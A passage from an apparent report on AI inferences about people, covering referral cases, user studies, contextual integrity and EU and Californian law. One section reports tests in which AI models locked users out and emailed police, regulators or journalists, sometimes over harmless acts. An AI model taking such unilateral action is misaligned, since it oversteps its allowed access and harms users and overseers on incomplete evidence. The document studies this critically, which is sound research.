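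Requiring a risk to be "imminent" limits false accusations, but it can also exclude people who are months away from acting. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a user in British Columbia after its automated systems flagged the user's conversations about gun violence. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the case and some had wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company decided that the account did not show a credible and imminent risk, and did not alert the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack and later found that the attacker had opened a second account.

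Later that month, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a chat. It said it would have referred the account under the new criteria.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the household several times over concerns about mental health, and had once taken away guns that they later returned. OpenAI did not know this history, and the police had not seen the conversations. Each had information that could have made the other's evidence much stronger, which is the best argument for referring some uncertain cases.

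The case is also a poor basis for choosing a threshold. To judge the June 2025 decision, we would need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming and led to nothing. Referring all of them would seem an obvious choice if there were ten, but the police could not have carefully followed up ten thousand. OpenAI has not published such a figure.

The opposite error is also well documented, though the clearest case concerns a suspected crime rather than a plan. In *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor. Google Flagged Him as a Criminal* (2022), Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on a San Francisco father whose son had a swollen penis. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and the father's phone copied them to his Google account. Google's software flagged them as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him.

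The San Francisco police obtained his searches, location history, messages and photos from Google, and concluded that no crime had occurred. They could clear him because they had more than the photographs to go on. Google's staff had reviewed the photographs without knowing that a doctor had requested them. Even after the police cleared him, Google refused to restore the account, so he lost his email, his contacts and years of family pictures.

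### Models that report people on their own initiative

In these cases, people at a company decided whether to contact the authorities, but an AI agent with access to email can contact them itself. Anthropic described this behaviour in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published with the model in May 2025. In tests where researchers gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to a computer's command line, and an instruction such as "take initiative" or "act boldly", it frequently took drastic action, including locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and the police.

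In one example, Claude worked for a fictional pharmaceutical company and found documents suggesting that the company had falsified the results of a clinical trial. Claude emailed a summary of the evidence to American regulators. Anthropic wrote that earlier models had behaved similarly, but less readily. Anthropic accepted that such reporting might be appropriate in principle, but warned that it could misfire if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

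Later tests suggest that this is a risk. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model tests another in simulated situations, and used it on 14 leading models. Some of them tried to report organisations for plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have responded to cues that suggest a scandal, such as secret memos and worried employees, rather than to whether anyone had done anything wrong.

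In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied what makes models more likely to report misconduct in staged scenarios. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. They rose considerably when the instructions encouraged the model to act morally, and fell when the model had a more complex task or was given more tools and a clear procedure to follow. Whether a model reports someone therefore depends partly on its task, tools and instructions, which are not evidence about the suspect.

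None of these experiments measures how often agents report real people. The researchers designed the situations to provoke a reaction, usually with far more incriminating evidence than an agent would normally find. In ordinary use, the base rate of wrongdoing would matter much more. An agent that handles a company's accounts will see many odd payments. Most have an innocent explanation that someone in the office could quickly give, but the agent may have no way to ask.

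Forbidding such reports altogether can also do harm. If managers are hiding a dangerous side effect, an agent that processes the trial data may be the only reader with no part in the fraud and no job to lose. Anthropic addressed this in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which sets out how the model should behave. The company accepted that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be right in principle, after the model had exhausted other options. But for now it asked Claude to rule this out, because the model's judgment was not yet good enough and mistakes could do serious harm. Claude can still raise concerns with the people it works for or refuse to continue the task.

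## How people judge inferences about them, and what harm can follow

Most inferences about people affect a recommendation or an advertisement, or appear on the user's own screen, and few reach the police. Whether an inference is acceptable depends partly on what the person it describes thinks of it. Researchers have shown people inferences drawn from their own chats and phones, and have tested whether people can predict what a model might infer.

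### Reactions to inferences from one's own chats

For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro and colleagues recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. A program read each person's exported chats and inferred things the person had not said about their identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. In each of these six categories, participants chose one inference that stood out to them, and the program added the most sensitive of the rest. Participants rated 215 inferences in all, then discussed them in interviews.

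Participants were mostly curious. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and afterwards they rated their interest at 4.3 and how upset they were at 1.7. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest (1.7) for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. One woman didn't dispute an inference that she might be socially isolated, but she was startled that her chats had revealed it.

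Participants were uncomfortable with about 65% of the inferences they rated inaccurate (22 of roughly 34), compared with 9% of those they rated accurate (15 of 166). In one case, the program took a detail from a job advertisement that a participant had pasted in and treated it as a fact about the participant. It also drew on messages written by another person who shared the account. People who objected to accurate inferences often did so because they had used ChatGPT for an unrelated purpose. One participant, who used it mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

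Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| User and purpose | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to target advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Each question combined both a user and a purpose, so it is impossible to tell from the ratings which mattered more. About half the participants also found the idea of tools acting on their behalf too abstract to distinguish from advertising.

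The average of 4.0 is a poor guide to what the public would accept. The 18 raters were at ease with AI and had volunteered to let a program read their chats, and nobody was going to act on the results. The differences in ratings between kinds of inference are more informative, because the same people rated all of them.

### Accuracy, comfort and willingness to share

The phone study, *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, asked 465 people similar questions. PRIVA-SEE had picked its statements partly for their sensitivity, and average comfort was lower, at about 3.5 out of 5.

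The PRIVA-SEE participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences, but with only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. The rank correlation between accuracy and comfort was 0.263, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers had reason to expect the opposite. They cite *What Does It Mean to Be Creepy?*, by Reitinger, Wen and colleagues, as evidence that people find accurate guesses creepy and wrong ones a relief. That study used a browser extension to show people how online trackers might see them.

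The correlation between accuracy and comfort is weak, and part of it may come from differences between people. The calculation pools everyone's ratings, so participants who give high ratings to everything would produce a positive correlation even if accuracy had no effect on comfort. However, comments suggest that some participants disliked errors because of what might follow. One whose income the system had overestimated wrote "I am so broke" and worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe the figure. Another was pleased to be thought rich. When participants were uncomfortable with an accurate inference, 65% of their explanations mentioned that the subject was sensitive or private.

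Before and after using the app, participants also rated their comfort with giving a social media app access to their phone's data. Comfort fell for all four kinds of data. The researchers' model implies that, for a participant with average ratings, the odds of choosing a higher comfort level fell by about 68% for photos, 56% for the calendar, 52% for location and 40% for contacts, which people were already reluctant to share.

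People who disliked the inferences changed their minds most. For photos, the odds fell by about 83% among participants whose comfort with the inferences was one standard deviation below average, compared with 39% among those one standard deviation above it. The paper's estimates hardly support its claim that accurate inferences increased the effect. The effect of accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from zero for photos, calendar and location, and tiny for contacts.

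In response to a final question, 52% of participants said they would handle permissions differently in future, 28% said they would not, and 13 people said they would share more. There was no comparison group, and participants who had just seen an app guess their debts could tell which answer a privacy researcher would want. The study also didn't check whether people later changed their permissions.

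Other ways of showing people their data have had less effect. In *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023), participants linked advertising interests to their own online activities, and their concern about Google's data collection did not change significantly. Earlier research found that people worried less after seeing Google's record of their activity. A specific statement about someone's therapy may affect people more than a label such as "outdoor sports", but neither study compared the two directly.

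### Foreseeing what a model can infer

People seldom see what a model has inferred about them, so they can protect themselves only if they can predict it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether 240 American adults could predict such inferences. Each participant read four short synthetic online comments and rated how likely it was that a language model could infer each of eight attributes, such as age, occupation or relationship status. The researchers had selected comments that each revealed only one of the eight, but did not tell participants this.

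Participants rated the revealed attribute "likely" or "very likely" to be inferable in 48% of cases. Choosing at random among the five ratings would have given 40%. Participants did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% recognised the revealed attribute in all four comments, and 14% recognised it in none. Frequent users of chatbots did no better than others.

The comparison with random ratings slightly understates how well people did. A second score in the paper implies that participants rated about 68% of the attributes that a comment didn't reveal as unlikely to be inferable. They therefore rated at most 32% of these as likely, compared with 48% of the attributes that a comment did reveal. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but they still missed about half of what a model could infer.

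Some of the "correct" answers are also debatable. The comment "Finally mastered sorting laundry correctly!" supposedly reveals that the writer is single. A participant who saw no evidence of that was arguably right, since married people also learn to sort laundry. But someone who wants to avoid being profiled has to anticipate a model's stereotyped inferences as well as its sound ones.

After learning which attributes a model could infer, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four, and 28% were not concerned about any. These ratings probably understate how concerned people would be about their own messages, because the comments described invented strangers.

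### Contextual integrity

The participants who accepted an inference for one purpose and rejected it for another were reasoning much in line with the theory of privacy called contextual integrity. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that information should move according to the norms of the setting it came from. A patient expects a doctor to discuss a diagnosis with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* calls this perhaps now the dominant theory of privacy among scholars of law and computer science who work on policy.

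Under this theory, privacy is different from secrecy, and sharing information is often proper. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes each movement of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it moves. Those terms, which she calls the transmission principle, might be confidence, consent or a legal duty. A change in any one feature can break a norm even if the others stay the same.

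Suppose a woman buys folic acid and nausea tablets from an online pharmacy. She has connected her inbox to an assistant so that it can find receipts for returns. A month later she asks it to suggest places for a week's holiday in the sun. It tells her that "since you're expecting", it has ruled out several countries because of the Zika virus, which can harm an unborn child.

| Feature | Pharmacy purchase | Holiday answer |
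|---|---|---|
| Subject | The customer | The customer |
| Sender | The customer | The assistant |
| Recipient | The pharmacy | The customer, and anyone looking at her screen |
| Type of information | Two products | A pregnancy |
| Terms | In confidence, to fill an order | Access to her inbox, given for returns |

The most important change that inference makes is to the type of information. Nissenbaum rejects the assumption, often made by companies, that if they may hold a list of purchases, they may also hold whatever they can infer from it. The norms for records of toiletry and vitamin purchases don't automatically apply to a pregnancy inferred from them, and she suggests that the stricter norms for pregnancy might instead apply to the vitamin purchases.

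The example also shows that Nissenbaum's five features omit how information is used. If the woman is alone, the assistant has told only her, and the main problem seems to be that it used a pharmacy receipt to plan a holiday. Nissenbaum says a colleague, Anupam Datta, has urged her to add use to the list and that she is increasingly persuaded.

A use of information that breaks a norm can still be justified, because new uses can be better than old customs. Nissenbaum would next weigh the interests of the people affected, wider values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the original setting. A warning about Zika could prevent serious harm, but customers who expect their pharmacy orders to reappear in other conversations may stop buying what they need. The assistant could avoid this conflict by saying that Zika is a risk for anyone who is or may become pregnant. That advice is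 just as useful if the woman is pregnant, and it is still correct if she bought the folic acid for her sister.

The theory is less decisive where people have not yet settled on norms, as with assistants that read an entire inbox. Nissenbaum accepts that many new practices have no obvious precedent and that established norms may simply suit the powerful.

### Harm from true and false inferences

The harm an inference can do depends on whether it is true and on who uses it. In the table, "documented" means the harm has happened to real people, and "argued" means the harm is plausible but supported only by reasoning, simulations or an unconfirmed story.

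| | Shown to the user | Acted on by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Discomfort (documented); exposure to a partner or family (argued) | Sale and theft of revealing data (documented); discrimination and higher prices (argued) |
| **False** | Discomfort at being misdescribed (documented); a partner's false suspicion (argued) | Benefits stopped, an account closed and a police investigation (documented) |

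A true inference can hurt a user even if they already knew it. One participant in the chat study had cared for someone while studying. The program inferred from this that she persevered under strain, and reading the statement brought back the memory of that period. The risk is greater when someone else can see the screen. An assistant that mentions a pregnancy, a debt or a solicitor on a shared tablet may reveal it to a partner before the user is ready. The best-known example of exposure to family, the story of the father and the Target coupons, remains unconfirmed.

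A false inference shown on the same screen can do similar damage. Suppose a man books a small flat for a colleague who is moving to the city, and his AI assistant later suggests furniture "for your new place". His wife may see this and conclude that he has taken the flat for himself, and the booking in his inbox will seem to confirm it.

When others act on a true inference, the person may lose a job, a discount or control over who knows about an illness. Nissenbaum mentions higher insurance premiums and poorer job prospects for people flagged by an analysis as likely to develop heart disease. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, use the marketing label "rural everlasting" for older, less educated people of low net worth in the countryside, who might then see fewer discounts or different prices. Nissenbaum presents these harms as possibilities, not recorded cases.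 The evidence on language models is also indirect, because Alavi and Nozari's headphone sales and the neighbourhood recommendations that varied with users' race both involved invented people.

Companies already trade the data that would make such treatment possible. According to *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Gravy Analytics in 2024 for selling people's locations without their consent. The data came from roughly a billion devices and included visits to medical offices and places of worship. The following year, hackers stole terabytes of the company's location data, gathered from thousands of apps, including several for tracking pregnancies. A buyer or thief could infer a lot from weekly visits to a clinic, but the paper doesn't link these data to any specific case of someone losing a job or paying a higher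 premium.

Acting on a true inference isn't always harmful to the public or unfair to the person. A tax office that correctly infers that someone is claiming money they aren't entitled to has good reason to stop paying them. But some of its inferences will be wrong, so it will also stop paying some people who are entitled to the money.

### A false inference about thousands of families

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally lose it if they move abroad. In 2025, HMRC compared its claims with the Home Office's travel records to find families who seemed to have left and not returned. This kind of data matching doesn't require a language model, but it also draws conclusions about people's lives from their records.

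A pilot in 2024 had gone fairly well. HMRC dropped 12% of the matches after checking payroll records, and 61% of its enquiries found an ineligible claim, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. In the first full rollout, from August to October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that HMRC wrongly stopped payments to about 13,700 of the families, while about 9,600 were ineligible and 500 cases were unresolved.

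Some of the travel records showed bookings for flights that people never took, and the system had in effect treated these bookings as proof of emigration. One family had stayed behind because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Others had planned business trips and changed their minds without cancelling the outward flight.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of over 8,000 genuine claimants who lost payments without warning. That is still about a third of the enquiries. The two counts may cover different stages of the scheme, since HMRC changed its process within weeks of the problems emerging.

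The travel records were nevertheless strong evidence. HMRC estimates that fraud and error account for 2% of Child Benefit spending, so a success rate of 40% is far better than choosing families at random, but most of the families had still done nothing wrong. The National Audit Office reports estimated savings of £60 million and a return of £14 for every £1 spent. An organisation can therefore profit from inferences that are usually wrong, because much of the harm from its mistakes falls on other people.

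The San Francisco father whom Google reported over medical photographs of his son is another documented case of false suspicion.

### Relatives who never agreed

Both British parents and the San Francisco father could at least dispute a claim about themselves, but relatives who appear in someone else's records may never learn that a claim exists. In the phone study, a participant summarised one of PRIVA-SEE's statements, drawn from the calendar entry that mentioned an ultrasound, as "my sister in law is pregnant". The sister-in-law had not agreed to take part in the study. The system also inferred from a contact labelled "Pediatric Medical Genetics" that the participant or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition, and the participant rated this accurate.

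Another participant objected on behalf of friends after the system detected a connection with addiction recovery. Such people can't refuse permission, and the system can make false inferences about them just as easily as true ones. These statements about third parties are documented, but so far there are only arguments that people might lose work, insurance or trust as a result.

### Three defences of inference

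Companies can reply that users supplied the data themselves, but people can agree only to what they can roughly foresee. The participants tested by Wang and colleagues missed about half of what a model could infer from a single comment. Some users do accept the loss of privacy. One participant in the chat study said that they had accepted it because they valued help with emails more. Many participants in that study also distinguished between describing themselves and pasting in material for a task. Someone who asks for help with a job advertisement hasn't thereby agreed to be profiled. The sister-in-law supplied no data at all, so companies can't use this defence for inferences about her.

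A better defence is that the inference helps. Participants in the chat study were more comfortable with an inference when they thought it was more useful for the system to know (a rank correlation of 0.61), and one said that saving time was worth being "a little creeped out". This defence is strongest when the person who gains from the inference also suffers from any mistake, as with a bad restaurant suggestion. It is much weaker when an advertiser gains and the user loses, or when taxpayers save money because a family goes without its benefit. A system can also often help without making the inference, as the general warning about Zika shows.

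The most appealing defence is that a competent friend might also notice the folic acid and guess, so it should be acceptable for an assistant to do the same. One answer is that a tactful friend would notice and say nothing. Friends also know a lot that the records leave out, such as whose baby the present was for.

Scale matters too. If an assistant with 100 million users wrongly infers that 1% of them are pregnant, it misjudges a million people, whereas a friend who guesses wrongly misjudges one. Scale also matters when the observations are accurate. Nissenbaum points out that a company that records someone's shopping trolley on ten different days learns things that ten people who each glimpse it on one of those days do not.

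A friend's impression also fades or changes, while a stored inference may last until someone deletes it. Participants in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* complained that a single request could become a lasting "core memory", and some wanted inferences to expire with the task. But friends gossip, and nobody can make them forget, whereas a company could design an assistant to forget.

Finally, an institution's wrong inference can be harder to correct than a friend's misunderstanding, which usually takes only a sentence to put right. The British parents had to find out why their money had stopped and then faced a form with 70 questions. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants during the rollout. It has since agreed to contact parents before suspending payments and to give them a month to reply, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*.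 Families can at least notice a missing payment. A customer who never receives a discount because a program has misread her shopping has no reason to suspect an error or try to correct it.

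## How the law treats inferred personal data

A customer who suspects that a shop or an assistant has inferred something false about her has more recourse in the European Union than in most of the United States. The main EU law is the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It has no separate rules for inferences, so courts and regulators have had to work out how its existing rules, written mostly with facts in mind, apply to them.

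### When a guess is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that this includes opinions and assessments. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. The Court decided that the examiner's comments were his personal data because they were about his performance and could affect him. By the same reasoning, a note in a customer's profile that she is "probably moving house" is her personal data, even if she is not moving.

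The GDPR doesn't apply to people acting for purely personal or household reasons. A husband who asks an assistant what his wife's receipts mean is therefore probably exempt, but the company that runs the assistant is not.

### Accuracy

The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. *Accuracy (Article 5(1)(d) GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, explains that a record of a past event can remain accurate after circumstances change. If a customer returns a novel from a series, the record of her order is still accurate, but a note that she enjoys the series may be false.

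A probability is harder to challenge as inaccurate than a flat statement such as "User is moving house". If a profile gives a customer a 70% chance of moving and she stays put, it isn't clear that the profile was inaccurate. *Nowak* offers her little help, because the Court did not let exam candidates use data protection law to dispute an examiner's conclusion. It said the examiner's comments would be inaccurate if they failed to record what the examiner had concluded. On that approach, a profile is accurate if it correctly reports the model's output, however bad the model is. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advises organisations to record such outputs as statistical guesses, not facts.

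Complaints about chatbots have tested the principle on simple factual errors. In 2024, noyb, a campaign group in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date. In 2025, the group complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. The same answer correctly gave his home town and number of children.

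Both errors raise the question of whether a company can meet its duty by warning that its chatbot makes mistakes, though neither was an inference from personal records. A task force of European regulators said in 2024 that such warnings help users but do not satisfy the accuracy principle. Errors are also hard to correct when a model writes each answer afresh. An assistant can delete a stored note that a user is pregnant, then draw the same conclusion from the same receipts a week later.

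### Access, correction and automated decisions

People have several rights over data about them, but some of these work poorly for inferences.

| Right in the GDPR | What a person can demand | Limit for inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of the data, including stored inferences | Companies can protect trade secrets and other people's data |
| Correction (Article 16) | Correction of inaccurate data | Predictions and probabilities are hard to prove wrong |
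| Portability (Article 20) | Data in a form that another company can use | Covers only data that the person provided |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to profiling for direct marketing, and sometimes for other purposes | Outside marketing, a company can continue if it has compelling reasons |
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Protection from significant decisions made solely by automated means | Allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws |

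Where Article 22 allows an automated decision based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to review it, give their own account and contest the result. The CJEU extended this protection in *SCHUFA* (2023). It held that a German credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that lenders rely on heavily, rejecting the agency's argument that it only calculated scores and left the decisions to lenders. A company that sells "likely to separate" scores to banks could therefore fall under Article 22 even though the banks decide who gets a loan.

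In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

These rights are of little use to people who don't know that an inference exists. A company that gets someone's data from another source must normally inform that person, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company behind the app would probably never inform the sister-in-law whose ultrasound appeared in a participant's calendar.

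### What a partner's name can reveal

The GDPR gives extra protection to special category data, such as data about ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. Companies may process this data only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent. How far this protects people from inference depends largely on whether it also covers ordinary data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact.

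The CJEU answered this in August 2022 in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20). To prevent corruption, Lithuanian law required public officials and the heads of organisations that received public money to declare their private interests, including details of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner". The state's ethics commission published the declarations online. OT, who headed one such organisation, did not file a declaration, and he challenged the commission's finding that he had broken the law.

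The Court first considered whether the state could publish the declarations. It accepted that fighting corruption was a legitimate aim, but Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* reports that it found the law had not struck a proper balance. The commission could check a partner's name for conflicts of interest without publishing it online.

The Court then considered whether the partner's name was special category data. A name is not sensitive in itself, but a reader who knows both partners' names can often deduce something about their sex life or sexual orientation. One argument against treating the name as special category data was that Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, opinions or beliefs, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, and "concerning" could suggest that a more direct connection is needed.

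The judges rejected that reading. According to Wiggin, a law firm, they thought it would distinguish between kinds of sensitive data in a way that did not fit the GDPR as a whole. They also pointed to the GDPR's aim of giving people extra protection where misuse of their data could do the most harm. Publishing data that could indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation therefore counted as processing special category data.

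The reasoning applies equally to a man who names a wife and one who names a husband, since either suggests a sexual orientation. Taken literally, it makes any company file that names an employee's spouse special category data. The judgment also didn't settle how reliable the deduction must be. In a 2023 case against Meta, the Court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A company therefore can't escape the rule by showing that its guess about someone's health was wrong.

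### Medicines that may be for someone else

Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-21/23, Lindenapotheke* describes a case about purchases. A German pharmacist used Amazon to sell non-prescription medicines that only pharmacies may sell. Customers entered their names, delivery addresses and the products they wanted. A competing pharmacist sued, arguing that these orders contained health data and that the seller needed the customers' consent.

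The case reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which asked the CJEU whether a competitor could sue over a breach of data protection law. The CJEU said that EU law allowed it. The German court also asked whether the orders were health data.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court, thought the orders were not health data because the link between an order and the customer's health was too uncertain (Fratini, 2024). People buy painkillers for relatives or to keep in case they need them. Treating every order as health data could also extend the special rules to a great deal of ordinary shopping.

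The Court disagreed, in these steps:

- Data concern health if someone could use them to draw conclusions about a person's health by comparison or deduction, as in the Lithuanian case.
- An order links a named customer to a product with known medical uses, which makes such a conclusion possible.
- The absence of a prescription doesn't matter, because a medicine sold without one can still reveal an illness.
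- The conclusion need not be certain. The order is health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer.

The Court also said that an order for someone else's medicine may reveal that person's health if the seller can identify them, for example because the parcel goes to their address or the customer mentions a family member in the order. An order of heart tablets delivered to the customer's father may therefore contain sensitive data about him, even if he has never used the website.

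In March 2025 the German court applied the ruling and found that the pharmacist had needed explicit consent. Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* considers what the judgment means for other retailers. Their position is less clear because the Court didn't say how probable a conclusion must be for the rule to apply. Containers for used needles seem close to medicines, and Berke and colleagues found that they were strongly associated with diabetes in Amazon purchase data. But the same study found that buying pickles was evidence of a customer's race. If any statistical link were enough, nearly every long purchase history would be special category data, and supermarkets would need explicit consent to keep one. A regulator could avoid this by limiting the rule to products whose ordinary use suggests the sensitive fact, but that would leave out the obscure correlations that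 trained classifiers use.

A broad reading would also mean that GPT-4o classed too few ChatGPT memory entries (7%) as special category data, since a partner's name alone could qualify.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Even where the GDPR covers an inference, it may give a person little chance to show that the inference was bad. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued this in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They called inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights over them than over the facts they provide. In their view, data protection law focuses too much on how companies collect data and too little on how they use it to evaluate people, and the CJEU had treated the quality of such evaluations as largely a matter for other laws.

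"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes rules for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage a reputation, or are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, the person could challenge the inference as unreasonable.

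Suppose a lender sees moving boxes and a single bed in a couple's shopping history, infers that they are separating and refuses to increase their joint mortgage. The lender would have to justify using household purchases, because customers don't expect them to affect a mortgage. It might be able to show relevance, because a separation can make repayments harder, but it would have to explain why income and payment history were not enough.

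The lender would have the most difficulty showing that the inference is reliable. Divorce is rare enough that even a strong clue leaves it unlikely, and the language model that Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested on Amazon purchases detected it no better than chance. Unless the lender had much better evidence from its own customers, it could not use the inference. If it did so anyway, the couple could explain that the bed was for a nephew and have the decision reconsidered.

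The main reply is that the GDPR already requires most of this. Companies must process data fairly, and the regulation's introductory text says that those who profile people should use appropriate statistical methods and minimise errors. On this view, regulators should enforce these duties, and a new right would mainly produce more documents that few people read. Critics can add that "acceptable" is vague, that detailed explanations may expose trade secrets, and that laws on credit, employment and discrimination are better suited to deciding which judgments are fair.

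This reply is stronger now than in 2019, because the two rulings on sensitive data filled part of the gap that Wachter and Mittelstadt described, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* improved the right to an explanation. But the statement about statistical methods is in a recital, which guides interpretation and doesn't create a duty by itself. Article 22 also doesn't cover most decisions in which a person meaningfully takes part. If a bank employee weighs the separation score with other evidence before refusing the couple, the couple may have no right to contest the refusal under that article, though the proposed right would still apply.

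### The Digital Omnibus

Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) describes the changes to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. The most important change for inferences was a new definition of personal data, under which information would not be personal for a company that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to reflect a September 2025 ruling on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Under the new definition, a company that inferred a pregnancy from the purchases of "customer 4417" could more easily have argued that the GDPR did not apply.

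An earlier, leaked draft of the proposal would also have limited special category protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact. This change would have undone much of the two CJEU rulings, but the Commission left it out of the published version.

On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they kept the existing definition of personal data but added rules on pseudonymisation. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. The position would let companies rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data without consent, though people could object.

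noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this a "digital expropriation" and argues that almost any use of personal data would become lawful if it happened in the context of AI. The June draft of the position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), was more limited. It kept the requirement to weigh a company's interests against those of the people concerned. It also excused only special category data that ended up in an AI system incidentally, despite efforts to keep them out, and it excluded data that the system received while in use. An assistant that inferred an illness from a user's inbox could not have relied on that exception.

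The same draft would make automated decisions easier to justify. A company could treat one as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The draft would also let companies refuse access requests if they could show that someone was abusing the right, for example by provoking a refusal to claim compensation. The Commission's broader wording referred to requests for purposes other than data protection, which might have included people who requested their ChatGPT data to donate it to researchers.

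None of this is law yet. Rudl reports that the European Parliament expected to agree on its own position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the member states. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament's talks had paused because of a dispute within its largest political group.

### Predicting crimes from profiles

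Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess the risk of someone committing a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. The reasoning resembles the presumption of innocence, in that the authorities should judge people on what they do rather than on what similar people tend to do. A police force could not, for example, use a model that labelled a man a likely burglar based only on his age, debts, neighbourhood and shopping.

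The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The Act allows AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. If witnesses saw the man leave a burgled house, the police could use a system to help analyse the evidence. A company that reviews a user's messages about a planned shooting also relies on more than a profile, since the messages may be direct evidence of intent.

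A system that uses one relevant fact alongside a profile may therefore be lawful even if it is wrong about nearly everyone it flags, which can happen when the crime is rare. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the changes keep the law's main provisions.

### California

California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them from other personal information to profile someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In March 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, advised that consumers can demand to see such inferences even if the business generated them itself or used public sources. The business usually has to disclose what it inferred about the person, but it can keep its algorithm secret.

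A consumer who can see an inference may not be able to have it deleted. California's privacy law lets consumers ask a business to correct inaccurate information, but the right to deletion covers information that the business collected from them, which may exclude its own inferences. The law also largely exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so it doesn't apply to many inferences from bank transactions.

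California gives businesses more freedom than the CJEU does when they hold sensitive data for purposes other than inferring characteristics about consumers. Consumers can limit certain uses of their sensitive information, but not if the business collects or processes it without that purpose. In the EU, a company's purpose doesn't determine whether the data are sensitive.

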